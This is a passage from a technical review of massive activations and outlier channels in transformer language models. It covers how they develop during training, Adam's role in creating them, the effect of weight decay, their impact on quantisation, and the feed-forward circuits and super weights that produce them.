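Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues then tried to predict the five parameters from a model's architecture, using features such as the layer's relative depth, the model's width and the number of attention heads. They held out a fifth of the layers, about 38, to test the predictions:

| Parameter | R² on held-out layers |
|---|---|
| K, the eventual level | 0.85 |
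| λ, the decay rate | 0.66 |
| A, the height | 0.48 |
| t₀, the starting point | 0.45 |
| γ, the time scale | 0.06 |

Architecture therefore predicts the eventual level well but barely predicts the time scale. Since γ strongly affects when a peak occurs, the timing probably depends on something other than architecture, such as the optimiser or the order of the data. The scores may be slightly too high, because each comes from the best of five prediction methods.

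The paper claims that designers could control massive activations through the choice of architecture. For example, layers in models with fewer attention heads per channel had higher values of K. But this is only a correlation within the Pythia family, where width, depth and head count mostly grow together and the feed-forward blocks always expand by a factor of four. Showing control would require training models that differ in only one of these features.

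### Early lock-in and late isolation

The curve shows the size of the largest activation but not which channel carries it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* followed individual channels in Pythia-410m. Channels 357, 130 and 966, the three largest at the sink token when training ends, were already the top three by about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through. The order of the lower-ranked channels was less settled. At step 8,000, its rank correlation with the final order was only about 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means an identical order. One channel that had stayed in fourth place later collapsed.

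Which channels are largest depends on the model's random seed, not on the input text. The top three were the same for ten unrelated passages, but they differ in the other two versions of Pythia-410m, where they are channels 110, 345 and 27 in one and 424, 584 and 216 in the other. The number of sink channels, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink token also vary between seeds. Small chance differences early in training therefore seem to determine which channels become large, and those channels then stay large.

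In the 51-million-parameter model, the leading channel settled by about step 5,000, which is similar to Pythia-410m. But the small model processed about 49,000 tokens per step and Pythia about 2 million, so the channel settled after roughly 0.25 billion tokens in the small model and 8 billion in Pythia. The number of updates may matter more than the amount of text, but this comparison can't establish that because the models also differ in size.

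After lock-in, the leading channels come to dominate the sink token. The usual measure is their share of the token's squared norm, the sum of their squared values divided by the sum for all channels. In Pythia-410m, the top three channels' share rose from 0.55 at step 16,000 to 0.99 at step 143,000. The sum of squared values for all the other channels, relative to the sum for those three, fell by a factor of about 80.

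The leading channels gained about 2.9 times as much as the other channels lost, so their growth was not just a redistribution of a fixed total. The overall size of the sink token rose and then declined. The middle-ranking channels shrank at different times, so there was no single moment of transition.

This later change is distinct from the early growth of the outliers. The max-to-median ratio, which the paper calls separation, had largely settled in Pythia-410m by about step 10,000. Isolation, the largest ratio between neighbours at the top of the ranking, started near 1 and was still climbing at the end of training. An invented example shows how one can change without the other:

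| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Eight largest channels | 100, 80, 60, 45, 35, 25, 18, 13 | 100, 80, 60, 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2 |
| Median of all channels | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 200 | 200 |
| Isolation | 1.4 | 15 |
| Top three's share of the eight channels' squared size | 0.82 | 0.998 |

The three largest channels are the same in both columns. Only the channels just below them have shrunk, and these are too few to affect the median of a thousand channels. Separation increases when the largest channel grows relative to a typical one, whereas isolation increases when the channels just below the largest few shrink.

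How long a model has trained affects whether its massive activations look like a separate category. The researchers' own models, which had 51 to 380 million parameters and trained on at most 2 billion tokens, still had a continuous range of channel sizes. The fully trained Pythia models have a few large channels, with a wide gap between these and the rest. Someone studying a small or briefly trained model could easily conclude that massive activations are just the top end of a continuum, which would be true of that model but not of the fully trained Pythia models.

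### The jump at 6.7 billion parameters

The best-known claim about size concerns outlier channels. Dettmers and colleagues reported a sudden change between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters: the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of tokens from 35% to 75%. Ordinary 8-bit methods began to fail at about the same size. Their detailed results cover ten models and put the starting values slightly lower, at 62% and 28%:

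| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier channels | Layers affected | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
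| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

These data show a jump, but its location is uncertain. The 6B model is EleutherAI's GPT-J, while the 6.7B model belongs to a family that Meta trained with its Fairseq software, so the comparison mixes a small difference in size with differences in training. The next smaller model in the Fairseq family has 2.7 billion parameters, so the change could have occurred anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion. Both shares also fell between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters within that family, so growth isn't steady there either.

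Dettmers and colleagues also plotted the shares against perplexity and described the result as a smooth exponential rise. On this view, outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, and size is only one of the things that improve its predictions. That would fit the training histories above, since perplexity also improves as a model trains.

The number of outlier channels supports this reading. It never falls as perplexity improves, but it can fall as models get larger, since the 1.3B Fairseq model has four and the 1.5B GPT-2 has two. The shares of layers and tokens support it less well. Between GPT-J and the 6.7B model, perplexity improves only from 13.8 to 13.3, yet the share of layers jumps from 62% to 100%. A smooth-looking line through ten points doesn't show that the underlying change is gradual.

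### Large models that quantise well

Size alone does not seem to explain why large models lose accuracy in 8 bits, because BLOOM-176B was much easier to quantise than OPT-175B, a Meta model of about the same size. In 2023, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues tested whether training choices could explain such differences in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*. They trained 6-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, varied the training settings, and measured how average accuracy on eight tasks changed after conversion to 8 bits.

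| Training choice | Better setting | Worse setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.1: −0.09% | 0.001: −1.36% |
| Gradient clipping, with weight decay of 0.001 | On: +0.41% | Off: −1.36% |
| Dropout | None: +0.32% | 0.8: −0.57% |
| Number format, with weight decay of 0.01 | bf16: +0.77% | fp16: −1.73% |

Gradient clipping limits the size of the gradient used for each update, and dropout switches off random units during training. bf16 and fp16 are both 16-bit number formats, but bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes. BLOOM used bf16 and OPT used fp16, which is consistent with the last row.

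The researchers then used the best settings to train models with up to 52 billion parameters. On three of the tasks, the largest model lost no accuracy at 8-bit precision, while OPT-66B, the OPT model closest in size, lost 42%. Large models therefore don't inevitably lose accuracy when they run at 8-bit precision.

The experiments do not explain OPT's collapse, however. The best and worst settings in the table differ by at most 2.5 percentage points, and none of the 6B runs came close to losing 42%. Ahmadian and colleagues also measured the damage from quantisation more directly than they measured outliers, so they have strong evidence that large models can be quantised well but weaker evidence about how many outlier channels those models have. The threshold of 6.0 from Dettmers and colleagues was too high to identify outlier channels across the new models, and adapted versions of the rule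 gave counts with no clear relation to the loss of accuracy.

### Peaks in recent open models

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, extends the comparison to newer models. It ran 27 checkpoints from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, and recorded the largest activation anywhere in each model. The survey measures extreme values like massive activations, so it does not directly test the claim about outlier channels at 6.7 billion parameters.

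Peaks usually grow with size within a family. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the largest activation is 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters, 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion. Google's Gemma 2 is an exception, because its 9B model peaks below its 2B model. Differences between families are far larger than this, even among models of similar size:

| Model | Largest activation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | About 1,850 |
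| Qwen2.5-32B | 30,848 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 |
| Gemma3-27B | 696,320 |

Peak activations don't consistently rise or fall in newer models. They rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, and they rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. In the two pairs compared, their peaks were 14 and 23 times lower than those of ordinary models of similar total size, but the models' training may also have differed.

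Massive activations remain common. The survey counts 20 of its 24 main checkpoints as having them under the criterion of Sun and colleagues, but the exact count is debatable. It includes Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, although their listed peaks and medians give ratios of only about 59 and 742, below the required 1,000.

The survey also found a peak of 43,008 in GPT-OSS-20B, although Qiu and colleagues reported no massive activations in GPT-OSS. Qiu and colleagues averaged over layers, which can obscure a large value that occurs in only a few, while the survey searched for the single largest value. The learned sink in GPT-OSS may therefore suppress massive activations less completely than Qiu and colleagues' result suggested.

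The survey includes one training history, from the open model Ling-mini. Its largest activation was 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens, 9,024 after 10 trillion, 9,600 after 15 trillion and 10,240 after 20 trillion. Each doubling of the training text added a similar amount, 1,376 and then 1,216, which resembles the logarithmic growth in Pythia's middle layers. Four checkpoints are too few to confirm that the growth is logarithmic, but they show that the largest activation can keep growing over trillions of tokens.

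Instruction tuning usually changes outliers much less. It left the peak activation of Qwen2.5-1.5B unchanged and raised that of the 7B model by only 0.5%, though it lowered the 32B model's from 30,848 to 22,144. Gu and colleagues also found almost the same attention sink rate in the chat and base versions of LLaMA2-7B.

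## Why does training make a few channels so large?

The strongest evidence points to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, as the cause. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so it treats single channels differently from mixtures of channels, even though nothing in a transformer's design singles out particular channels. Attention sinks and weight decay then affect how large the activations become.

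### An architecture with no preferred channels

Rotating the residual stream replaces every token's vector h with Rh, where R is a rotation matrix. Rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm without learned weights turns Rh into R · norm(h). Every block reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If the reading matrices undo R and the writing matrices apply it, the model's predictions stay exactly the same, even though every channel now holds a mixture of the old channels.

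All these rotated versions are equally good, so a large feature should point in an arbitrary direction, spread over all the channels. In a model with 4,096 channels, a vector of length 2,600 would then have a magnitude of about 41 in a typical channel. In real models, nearly all of the vector's length comes from one or two channels. Researchers say such a model has a privileged basis, meaning that its individual channels are special even though the architecture treats all directions nearly alike.

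Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels reached values above 6. They also used a measure that needs no threshold, ordinary kurtosis, which they computed over the channels of each token and averaged over tokens. The coordinates of a random direction follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3, so a higher score means that the channels are special. (He and colleagues use a different formula for kurtosis, with a minimum of 1.) The model scored far above 3. When the researchers randomly rotated the activations, the score dropped to almost exactly 3.

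Outliers form even without LayerNorm, which was an obvious possible cause because its averaging and per-channel weights both break the rotation symmetry. When the researchers replaced it with an RMSNorm that had a single learned weight for all channels, the new model performed just as well and its outliers were slightly more extreme.

Another suspect was numerical precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might help to keep large and small features in separate channels. But rotating the weights of the trained model, which mixes the channels, changed its loss by a tiny amount, much less than a change of random seed did. (The loss is the prediction error that training reduces.)

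The researchers then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In the first, all blocks shared one rotation. The residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated vectors that the blocks received. In the second, each block had its own rotations for reading and writing, and only slight outliers formed. Both models reached about the same loss as an ordinary model.

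Outliers therefore follow the axes along which the weights are stored, and they arise only when many layers share those axes. Adam works along the same axes, so Elhage and colleagues suspected it was the cause. They reached this suspicion by ruling out other explanations and did not test it by training a model with a different optimiser.

### How Adam breaks the symmetry

At each training step, the optimiser receives a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight:

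m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here g is the gradient for the weight w, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v removes most of the gradient's scale, so a weight whose gradient is 0.0001 at every step moves almost as far as one whose gradient is 1 at every step.

Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have a gradient of (0.8, 0.6). SGD moves them in the opposite direction to this gradient. Adam's first step divides each coordinate by its own size, so it moves them in the opposite direction to (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the gradient becomes (1, 0), Adam moves the weights in the opposite direction to (1, 0), which is (0.8, 0.6) in the old coordinates. Rotating the axes therefore changes Adam's step but not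 SGD's, even though the loss and the starting point are the same.

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) proves a general version of this and tests it inside attention heads. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves every attention score unchanged, so Singh could give two transformers differently rotated starting weights and still have them compute the same function. Under gradient descent, the two models stayed equivalent. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. They did not separate under a version of Adam that used one shared scale for all coordinates.

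Training the same model with Adam and with SGD gives more direct evidence that Adam causes outliers than their dependence on the axes does. A 12-million-parameter transformer trained with Adam on simple children's stories developed clear outlier channels, and its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100. With SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients but does not rescale each coordinate separately, excess kurtosis stayed near 0. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why such comparisons are rare in larger language models.

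He et al. controlled for training speed by using a small image classifier on which Adam and SGD learn about equally fast. Adam again produced higher kurtosis than SGD, so slow training is unlikely to be why SGD avoids outliers.

Kurtosis falls both when large features disappear and when they are spread over more channels, so it can't be used to determine which of these SGD causes. The length of a token's whole vector can distinguish the two, because spreading a feature by rotation doesn't change that length. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that switching from Adam to SGD removed the peaks in this length at sink tokens, while the attention sinks remained. Adam therefore seems to contribute both to the size of massive activations and to their alignment with single channels.

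Some optimisers keep Adam's scaling and change only the axes along which it is applied. OrthoAdam, introduced in *From Attention to Activation* (2024), rotates the gradients before computing the running averages, which effectively eliminated the outliers. SOAP, which runs Adam along rotated axes chosen from the gradients, had a similar effect in the language models of He and colleagues. Per-coordinate scaling seems to produce outlier channels only when its coordinates line up with the channels.

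### Design choices that raise or lower outliers

He et al. measured how various training choices affected kurtosis in the residual stream. Their measure does not separate outlier channels from massive activations, so the results below concern both.

In one set of experiments, they trained 125-million-parameter models on about 12 billion tokens, then converted them to 8 bits. They compared the standard block with their own Outlier Protected block. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that ε returns to its default in the SOAP run.

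| Training setup | Standard block: kurtosis | Standard block: perplexity, before → after 8-bit | Protected block: kurtosis | Protected block: perplexity, before → after 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.6 | 16.00 → 63.4 | 3.6 | 15.64 → 16.01 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 → 105.9 | 7.1 | 15.15 → 15.78 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 15.40 → 59.0 | 12.0 | 14.96 → 15.60 |
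| Adam's ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 15.19 → 216.2 | 6.0 | 14.89 → 15.62 |
| SOAP instead of Adam | 5.1 | 14.80 → 16.43 | 1.2 | 14.71 → 14.87 |

Removing dropout and raising the learning rate improved the models' predictions but also increased kurtosis. A larger ε in Adam reduced kurtosis. This is consistent with per-coordinate scaling being responsible, because ε limits how much Adam can amplify small gradients. SOAP reduced kurtosis by far the most in the standard block, and it also improved perplexity.

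Lower kurtosis doesn't guarantee less damage from quantisation. With the standard block, raising ε lowered kurtosis but increased the 8-bit perplexity from 59.0 to 216.2, although the 8-bit figures for this block vary widely between repeats. The dropout result differs from that of Ahmadian and colleagues, whose models lost less accuracy at 8 bits when trained without dropout.

Learning rate matters partly because of how changes to the squared activation accumulate over training. If a step changes an activation x by Δ, x² changes by 2xΔ + Δ². The first term can be positive or negative, so it can cancel over many steps, but Δ² always increases the total. Δ is proportional to the learning rate, so dividing the learning rate by three divides Δ² by nine. He et al. found that second-order terms of this kind drove the rise in kurtosis when they trained without momentum. With ordinary momentum the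 first-order terms dominated, so this explanation may not apply to standard training.

Normalisation also promotes outliers, though its learned weights are not needed. LayerNorm, RMSNorm and an RMSNorm without learned weights all led to high kurtosis, and the version without weights had the highest. The Outlier Protected block therefore removes normalisation from the inputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Two other changes keep training stable:

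- It multiplies each block's output by a factor below 1, which is smaller in deeper models.
- It normalises the queries and keys, so that attention scores cannot grow until each token attends to only one other.

The researchers also built up the Outlier Protected block in stages, using 130-million-parameter models. The standard version, with RMSNorm, reached a peak kurtosis of 132 at the input to the second layer. Scaling down the block outputs reduced the peak to 46, and normalising the queries and keys as well reduced it to 13. The full block reached 4.3. A variant that kept normalisation before the query and key weights, but not before the values or the feed-forward block, did about as well, at 2.5. The location of normalisation therefore matters more than whether a model has any.

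The Outlier Protected block predicted text almost as well as the standard design. At 1.2 billion parameters, both had a perplexity of 13.9. At 7 billion parameters, after 6 billion tokens, their losses were similar, but the standard design's kurtosis, averaged across layers, had reached over 600, while the Outlier Protected block's stayed below 10. Raising ε also kept the standard 7B model's kurtosis below 10, but it slowed training considerably.

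He and colleagues connect these results through the similarity of tokens. If the activations are scaled so that their average square is 1, then for n tokens and d channels:

n²d · Kurt + Σ_{i≠j} (Σ_a x_ai x_aj)² = Σ_{a,b} (x_a · x_b)²

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared dot products between tokens. If every token has the same length, this sum is n times larger when all the tokens are identical than when they are all at right angles to each other. So when tokens become more alike, the left-hand side must grow, either through higher kurtosis or through stronger correlations between channels. In a 1.2B model, the layer where kurtosis peaked above 1,000 was also the layer where tokens were most alike, with an average correlation above 0.8.

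Rotating the residual stream leaves the right-hand side unchanged but changes how the left-hand side is divided between kurtosis and correlations. Similar tokens therefore make outliers possible, and the optimiser affects whether the result is a few large channels or many correlated ones.

### Gradients at the sink token

Normalisation and Adam do not explain why the most extreme values appear at sink tokens. Chen and Yao look for the reason in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients from the loss back through the layers.

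An attention head's output at token t is y_t = Σ_s a_ts v_s, where a_ts is the weight that token t gives to token s, and v_s is the value vector of token s. Changing v_s therefore changes every later output in proportion to a_ts. If g_t is the gradient that reaches y_t, the gradient on v_s is:

∇v_s = Σ_{t≥s} a_ts g_t

The attention weights that carry information forward from a token also carry gradients back to it. If 1,000 tokens each give the first token half their attention, any component their gradients share is multiplied by 500 in the gradient at the first token's value vector. A token halfway through the text that receives a weight of 0.001 from each of 500 later tokens receives only 0.5 times that component. Chen and Yao call the build-up at the first token a gradient sink.

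Normalisation can counteract it. RMSNorm gives the same output for a vector x and for the same vector multiplied by 10. A small change to the larger vector therefore has a tenth of the effect, so the gradient on it is also ten times smaller. In general:

‖∇x‖ ≤ max|γ| · ‖∇y‖ / rms(x)

where y is the output of RMSNorm, γ holds its learned weights, and rms(x) is the root-mean-square size of the token. Take a token with 2,600 in one of 4,096 channels and 0.2 in the others. Its root-mean-square size is about 41, compared with 0.2 for a token without the massive activation, so normalisation shrinks its gradient about 200 times more.

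Measurements in models of up to 9 billion parameters fit this account. Just after normalisation, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. The excess came mainly through the value vectors. The imbalance largely disappeared in the residual stream before normalisation, because normalisation shrank gradients most at the tokens where they had grown most in the attention block.

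Chen and Yao tested this idea by training models with V-scale, a change to the value vectors that weakens the gradients of short ones. The first token's value vector is usually much shorter than the rest, so V-scale acts mostly on the sink. If massive activations grow in response to gradient sinks, they should be smaller in models where V-scale already weakens those gradients.

The massive activations shrank, but the attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers. The 1-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 22.83 on Wikipedia text, compared with 22.84 for the ordinary version. V-scale also changes the values the model uses to make predictions, which could have caused the shrinkage. But a control that altered only the gradients also suppressed massive activations while keeping the sinks.

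*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* confirms in a 51-million-parameter model that the gradient depends on the size of the whole token. When large channels were removed one at a time, the product of the sink token's gradient and its root-mean-square size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the massive activation changed the token's size by only about 5%, because many other channels in this small model were also large.

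The gradient account can explain why a sink token becomes large, but not why its size is concentrated in so few channels. A token could reach a root-mean-square size of 41 by having a value of 41 in every channel, and normalisation would shrink its gradient just as much. Adam's preference for particular axes could explain the concentration. The inequality also sets no upper limit on a token's size, so something else must stop the growth.

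Other evidence fits the gradient account but also fits another explanation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* replaced RMSNorm in a 7-billion-parameter model with DynamicTanh, a function that squashes each channel separately. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 61.0%. DynamicTanh has no shared divisor, so a large value in one channel cannot shrink the gradients of the others. Sun and colleagues instead argue that, without a shared divisor, a huge value can't turn the token into the nearly constant vector that heads use as a sink.

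### Growth against weight decay

Weight decay appears to set the limit. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* models the weights that write to the largest channel, collected in a vector w. AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, updates them by:

w ← w − η(u + λw)

where u is the gradient after Adam's scaling and λ is the strength of the decay. The weights grow as long as the push from the gradient along w is stronger than the pull of decay, that is, while −(w · u) / ‖w‖² is greater than λ. They stop growing when the two are equal.

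Suppose that the activation's size A is proportional to the length of w, and that the push weakens as 1/A. The pull of decay strengthens in proportion to A. At the peak:

c / A = λA, so A = √(c / λ)

The peak size is therefore proportional to λ^(−1/2), so quadrupling the decay halves the peak. The researchers trained the 51M model with decay strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and measured an exponent between −0.51 and −0.57, depending on the estimation method.

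That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the 1/A rule to match the measured exponent. The growth before the peak is a better check. If the push weakens as 1/A, the weights should grow with the square root of time, and they did.

Stronger decay also made the peak come earlier, by about the same number of steps each time the decay doubled. Without decay, there was no peak during the run. In a separate test, the researchers resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak. The median activation kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate. The massive activation levelled off rather than falling at a constant learning rate, so this test is stronger evidence about the overall scale of activations than about the largest one.

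Adam can also help sustain a large channel by amplifying small gradients that keep pointing the same way. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients pushed the large channels with a relative strength of only about 0.0001, far below the decay strength of 0.01, but after Adam's scaling the push exceeded the decay.

Sun and colleagues tested weight decay and other settings in their 7-billion-parameter models, changing one at a time:

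| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Weight decay: 0 instead of 0.1 | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Learning rate: a quarter | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate: half | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate: double | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate: four times | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate held constant after warm-up | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
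| Adam's β₂: 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| Adam's β₂: 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Training text: 200 instead of 100 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Without weight decay, the largest activation more than tripled, but perplexity became slightly worse and attention sinks less common, so the extra size evidently did not help the model. Sun and colleagues suggest that once a massive activation dominates its token, normalisation produces a nearly constant vector, so further growth changes little.

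The learning rate has a less regular effect. The largest activation rose with it up to the baseline setting and then fell, so the advice to lower it to avoid outliers doesn't hold over the whole range. The effect of longer training varies between models. Doubling the training text halved the largest activation, even though perplexity improved and sinks became more common, but Ling-mini's largest activation kept growing over trillions of tokens.

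### The later decline and the surviving channels

The balance between growth and decay describes the massive activation's rise and peak, but not its decline. With a decay strength of 0.1, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* found that the weights that write to the channel grew in length from 10.8 to 11.5 during the decline, although one would expect them to shrink. The activation still shrank because the amount produced per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The researchers do not know why the weights came to produce less.

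It is also unclear why some large channels survive while others collapse. In Pythia-410m, Adam's scaling kept the push on the large channels as a group above the level of decay, but the values for the survivors overlapped with those for the channels that later collapsed. The raw gradients of the two groups were also similar in size. In repeated runs of the 70M and 160M Pythia models, the number of survivors did not depend on how much attention the sink received. On text that the model had not trained on, one surviving channel had a negative push, which should have made it shrink.

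## Which weights produce outliers?

A massive activation comes from a few weights in one or two early feed-forward blocks. These weights amplify one particular direction in the block's input, and the input for the first token of a text nearly always points in that direction. Many outlier channels instead come from the learned weights of normalisation layers.

### Injection, carrying and cancellation

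*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun and colleagues, follows the largest channels through all 64 blocks of LLaMA2-7B. Each of the model's 32 layers has an odd-numbered attention block and an even-numbered feed-forward block. Up to block 3, the first token's values are about as large as those of other tokens. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, then outputs extreme values in a few channels and adds them to the residual stream. Later blocks typically add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to those channels, so the values barely change. Block 62 then cancels them by outputting values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

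Other models follow the same sequence:

| Model | Number of blocks | Injecting blocks | Cancelling blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

All the injecting blocks are feed-forward blocks, but attention blocks (55, 79 and 95) take part in the cancelling.

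*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports that an early layer of LLaMA2-13B adds −1,211 to channel 4743 at the first token, and the last two layers add 415 and 824, a total of 1,239, nearly cancelling it. Raman et al. also removed the residual connections throughout LLaMA-13B. The massive activations disappeared from the middle layers but remained in the early and late ones, so the middle layers only carry what an early layer produced.

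### A quadratic amplifier

Most current models use a feed-forward design called SwiGLU, in which each internal unit multiplies two projections of the normalised input h:

z_i = SiLU(g_i · h) × (u_i · h)

Here g_i and u_i are unit i's rows in the gate projection and up-projection weight matrices. SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)) is close to 0 when x is strongly negative and close to x when x is strongly positive. For example, SiLU(5) is 4.97. The down-projection then computes channel k's output as the weighted sum y_k = Σ_i D_ki z_i, where D_ki is the weight from unit i to channel k.

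At tokens with massive activations, Sun and colleagues found that SiLU leaves the gate values nearly unchanged. Without it, the output becomes a quadratic form in h:

y_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki (g_i · h)(u_i · h) = hᵀ U_k h, where U_k = Σ_i D_ki g_i u_iᵀ

Only the symmetric part of U_k, S_k = ½(U_k + U_kᵀ), affects the result. A symmetric matrix can be split into perpendicular directions s_j of length 1 (its eigenvectors), each with its own gain λ_j (its eigenvalue):

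y_k ≈ Σ_j λ_j (s_j · h)²

In an ordinary channel of LLaMA2-7B, no eigenvalue stands out. In the massive-activation channels, one is orders of magnitude larger than the others, so y_k ≈ λ(s · h)². Normalisation gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of channels. If θ is the angle between h and s, then s · h = √d cos θ, and:

y_k ≈ λ d cos²θ

Suppose that d is 4,096 and λ is 0.8:

| cos θ | Output in channel k |
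|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,654 |
| 0.5 | 819 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 1/64, typical of a random direction | 0.8 |

Only a token closely aligned with s produces an output in the thousands. Its projection onto s is about 58 times that of a random vector, so the squared projection is about 3,300 times as large.

A real block would not produce a massive activation for a token whose h points in exactly the opposite direction, although the formula predicts one there too. Reversing h makes the strongly positive gate value strongly negative, and SiLU maps strongly negative values to almost zero.

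Raman and colleagues recorded the intermediate values in layer 2 of LLaMA-3.2-3B. The largest gate value was 13.67, and SiLU left it at 13.67. Multiplying it by the up-projection value of −36.5 gave about −499. The block's two largest outputs had magnitudes of 328 and 303. When the researchers removed the extreme product, the largest output fell to 24.

### One unit and its super weight

A single internal unit can supply almost the whole amplifier. If unit i dominates the sum, U_k is roughly D_ki g_i u_iᵀ, and its symmetric part has two nonzero eigenvalues at most:

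½ D_ki (g_i · u_i ± ‖g_i‖ ‖u_i‖)

If g_i and u_i are parallel, one eigenvalue is D_ki ‖g_i‖ ‖u_i‖ and the other is zero. If they are at right angles, the two eigenvalues are half that size and have opposite signs. Sun and colleagues found that the rows g_i and u_i are nearly collinear in the units that matter, and that the weights D_ki from those units are unusually large.

The super weights that Yu and colleagues discovered are such weights. Theirs in LLaMA2-7B links unit 7890 to channel 2533. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, reached the same unit by another route. They looked for the units that wrote the largest vectors at the first token, then set these candidates to zero to see which of them shrank the very long vectors that appear when a text repeats one token many times. In LLaMA2-7B this identified units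 7890 and 10411, in the layer that contains block 4. (They call it layer 1 because they count from zero.)

One unit can write to several channels, which explains why massive activations appear together and in nearly fixed proportions. If unit 7890 writes to two channels, the ratio of their values is the ratio of two fixed weights, whatever the token. The four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, which occur at two tokens and in two channels, fit this well, since the ratios 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 agree to within 1%.

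The circuit also shows why a weight's size doesn't reliably predict whether it is a super weight. The gain depends on the lengths of g_i and u_i as well as on D_ki, and it has no effect unless some token points in the trigger direction. Even a very large D_ki does almost nothing if its unit stays near zero. That could explain why zeroing the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. By contrast, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* found severe damage in all five models where it zeroed the positions that Yu and colleagues had listed.

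Compression can lose a super weight despite its large value. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) approximated the LLaMA2-7B down-projection that contains a super weight using only the matrix's strongest patterns, and restoring the weight took at least 1,500 of them. A layer without a super weight gave similar results, so the difficulty isn't specific to super weights.

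*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) defines "massive weights" on the input side of the same circuit, as the gate and up rows of the units with the largest products. Oh et al. found these weights in layer 2 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 4 of 80 in the 70B model and layer 6 of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B. Mixtral-8x7B has eight alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer, and in the layer with the massive weights it sends the beginning-of-sequence marker almost entirely to one of them.

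They also tested how much of this layer a model needs. In Llama-3-8B, they kept the gate and up rows of the top five units and zeroed all the others in that layer. Average accuracy on five tasks fell only from 73.0% to 71.0%, although perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.75 to 10.15. The 70B model's accuracy fell much more, from 80.1% to 59.4%. Creating massive activations therefore seems to be the block's main function in the smaller model, but not in the larger one.

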